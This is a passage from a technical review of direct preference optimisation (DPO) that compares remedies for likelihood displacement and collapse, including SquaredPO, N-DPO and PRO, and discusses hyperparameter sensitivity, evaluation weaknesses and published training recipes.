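SquaredPO avoided DPO's collapse, but it hardly improved the model either, with a best win rate barely above 50%. These results don't show whether SquaredPO can learn as much as DPO from data that allow larger improvements. Pipano and colleagues chose β and the other settings for DPO and did not tune them for their own loss, which may have reduced its win rate.

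Preferred responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, though less than under DPO. Of those that fell in the first epoch, only 4% kept falling in each of the next three, compared with 99.6% under DPO. Pipano and colleagues attribute this to a restraint that grows as a response becomes less likely. But the SquaredPO loss doesn't rule out displacement. Moving a pair from z+ = 2 and z− = 0.5 to z+ = 0.2 and z− = 0.05 lowers the loss, even though both responses become ten times less likely. So it may matter more that the push fades early than where the loss has its minimum. Pipano and colleagues prove only that their condition is necessary, not that it is sufficient.

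### Controlling the pair's total probability

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* proposes N-DPO, which adds a penalty when the two responses together gain or lose probability:

λ·(log[(p+ + p−)/(q+ + q−)])².

Here p+ and p− are the geometric means of the responses' token probabilities under the current model, and q+ and q− are the same means under the reference model. If the means start at 0.5 and 0.4, moving them to 0.6 and 0.3 adds no penalty, but lowering them to 0.4 and 0.2 adds a penalty of 0.16·λ. The sum of the means falls when both responses become less likely, though it isn't a true probability because it uses per-token averages. The correction mostly raises the probabilities of the least likely tokens, which helps because a few tokens account for much of the displacement.

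N-DPO did better than DPO on all three models in that paper, with chat scores of 25.5% for Mistral, 25.0% for Llama and 9.9% for OLMo. On the other tests, Mistral lost 1.0 point, while Llama gained 3.0 and OLMo 0.7. N-DPO also averages the DPO loss over tokens, but averaging alone did worse. The penalty was less reliable with SimPO, a preference loss with no reference model. It raised OLMo's chat score from 5.2% to 8.7%, but the average on the other tests fell by 4.8 points, compared with 0.7 without it. Developers also have to choose λ, though results varied little across the values tried.

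Guo and colleagues account for all the remaining responses as well. Their method, *proximalized preference optimization* (PRO), treats every response outside the data as one large response, H. Its probability is easy to compute, because it is whatever the labelled responses leave over. The version for comparisons adds artificial ties between H and each labelled response. For a single pair, the loss amounts to

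−log σ(β·m) + w·[D(β·(ℓ+ − ℓ_H)) + D(β·(ℓ− − ℓ_H))],

where D is the restraining part of the DPO loss from their earlier decomposition, ℓ_H is the log-ratio of H, and w is a weight. D is lowest when its argument is zero, so the new terms pull each labelled response back towards its reference probability. If w = 1, β = 0.1 and both responses are too rare to affect ℓ_H, the loss is lowest at log-ratios of about 7.6 and −7.6. Ordinary DPO has no finite minimum for such a pair.

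Guo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, trying a range of β for every method. PRO's best score on AlpacaEval 2 was 20.2%, and DPO's was 18.4%. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, PRO scored 29.0% and DPO 19.2%. DPO was slightly ahead on ARC, a set of science questions. In a separate run on Anthropic-HH, DPO's responses grew much longer and its win rate fell as training went on, while PRO's stayed fairly steady.

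PRO can't stop a bad unseen response inside H from gaining probability from a good one. Guo and colleagues consider this a minor problem because most unseen responses start out extremely unlikely. But H holds almost all of the model's probability, so PRO protects the labelled responses much better than the rest of the output. PRO can also need careful tuning. In a harder test that used separate good and bad labels and discarded 99% of the good ones, raising the weight on the restraint from 2.5 to 17.5 increased the win rate from 6% to 57%.

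### Better settings and earlier stopping

DPO was as good as the alternatives after one epoch in both the SquaredPO experiment and χPO's main test at β = 0.05. A developer who stops after one epoch has little to gain from a loss that prevents collapse in the fourth. One epoch can still be too long when the constraint is weak, since quality peaked within the first quarter of an epoch in many of the runs by Rafailov and colleagues.

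*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the learning rate and β matter, using Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters trained with many combinations of the two. At 4 billion parameters, the paper's ratings imply that the model trained with the best combination would beat the one trained with the worst in about 85% of comparisons, and the model from before DPO in 73%. The model trained with the worst combination would beat the pre-DPO model only about a third of the time, so bad settings alone can make DPO harmful.

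A larger β was not always safer. The 4-billion-parameter model got its best chat results with a β of only 0.01 and a very low learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷. Its scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following were best at the same β but with a learning rate five times higher. The best learning rate was generally lower for larger models, and settings that worked for one model size or dataset often failed on another.

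Held-out preference loss was a poor guide to these choices. On a scale where 0 is the best available combination and 1 the worst, the combination with the lowest loss averaged 0.62 for chat quality. At 0.6 billion parameters, it was the worst of all. This is partly because the loss depends directly on β. For the same policy, a margin of 20 gives a loss of 0.60 at β = 0.01 and 0.13 at β = 0.1. But when Mahadik and colleagues compared only runs with the same β, the rank correlation between low loss and overall quality still varied from −0.67 to 0.67 across model sizes. The loss also doesn't show whether probability has moved to bad responses outside the data.

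Judging samples from several checkpoints takes more work, but it measures the output directly. The ranking of settings after 20 to 30% of training already gave useful information about the final ranking, so a developer can drop poor settings early instead of training every one to the end. Two judge models ranked the settings similarly for models of 1.7 billion parameters or more, with rank correlations of at least 0.90, but at 0.6 billion the correlation was −0.27.

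The optimiser can also weaken the restraint in DPO. Adam rescales gradients, so it can keep taking steps of nearly the same size after DPO's gradients have shrunk. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* reports frequent sudden collapses in DPO training, and fewer after raising Adam's epsilon, a small constant that limits this rescaling. Raising epsilon slows learning, but a higher learning rate can compensate.

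### Why the comparisons are hard to trust

Losses are hard to compare because their results differ so much between good and bad settings. A new method can look much better than DPO because DPO was run with a poor learning rate or for too many epochs. The tests by Guo and colleagues are fairer than most because they used the best β for each method, and *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* also searched for good settings for each method. However, a new loss often has an extra weight to tune, which allows more chances of a good result.

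Another weakness is that much of the evidence for gating comes from a small model, Pythia-410M, which is smaller than the 0.6-billion-parameter model on which the judges disagreed. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide an even weaker test in *Proximal Preference Optimization*. Their loss limits a response's influence on training once its probability has moved more than 15% from a recent snapshot, and it adds a KL penalty. In a GPT-2 model with about 120 million parameters, this reduced the final KL from 1.13 to 0.87 nats per token. But they trained on 400 pairs per dataset and measured quality by how accurately the models ranked 100 other pairs. This accuracy has a standard error of about 5 points, and it doesn't measure the quality of the text the models write.

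When researchers do assess the text their models generate, they mostly rely on AI judges and a few chat benchmarks. Lan and colleagues added a human evaluation, but only with 1,000 prompts and one family of models. Nobody has yet compared all these remedies on the same large models and data while putting as much effort into tuning DPO as into tuning the remedies.

### What published training recipes use

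Published recipes rely mainly on short training and low learning rates. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) reports one epoch of DPO with β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* uses the same β and peak learning rate for two epochs and calls its procedure standard. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) trains for exactly one epoch and tunes the learning rate and β.

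*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* also divides each log-ratio by the length of the response, as does the OLMo-2 setup in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026). The OLMo-2 setup uses β = 5, which for a 200-token response has the same effect as β = 0.025 in ordinary DPO. Values of β are therefore comparable only between recipes that treat length the same way.

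The TeleChat2 developers also add a supervised term with a weight of 0.2 and call it crucial for performance, which contrasts with the poor chat scores on UltraFeedback. They exclude the tokens that end a response from the loss. Both responses in a pair contain these tokens, so DPO would otherwise raise the probability of the same token in one response and lower it in the other.
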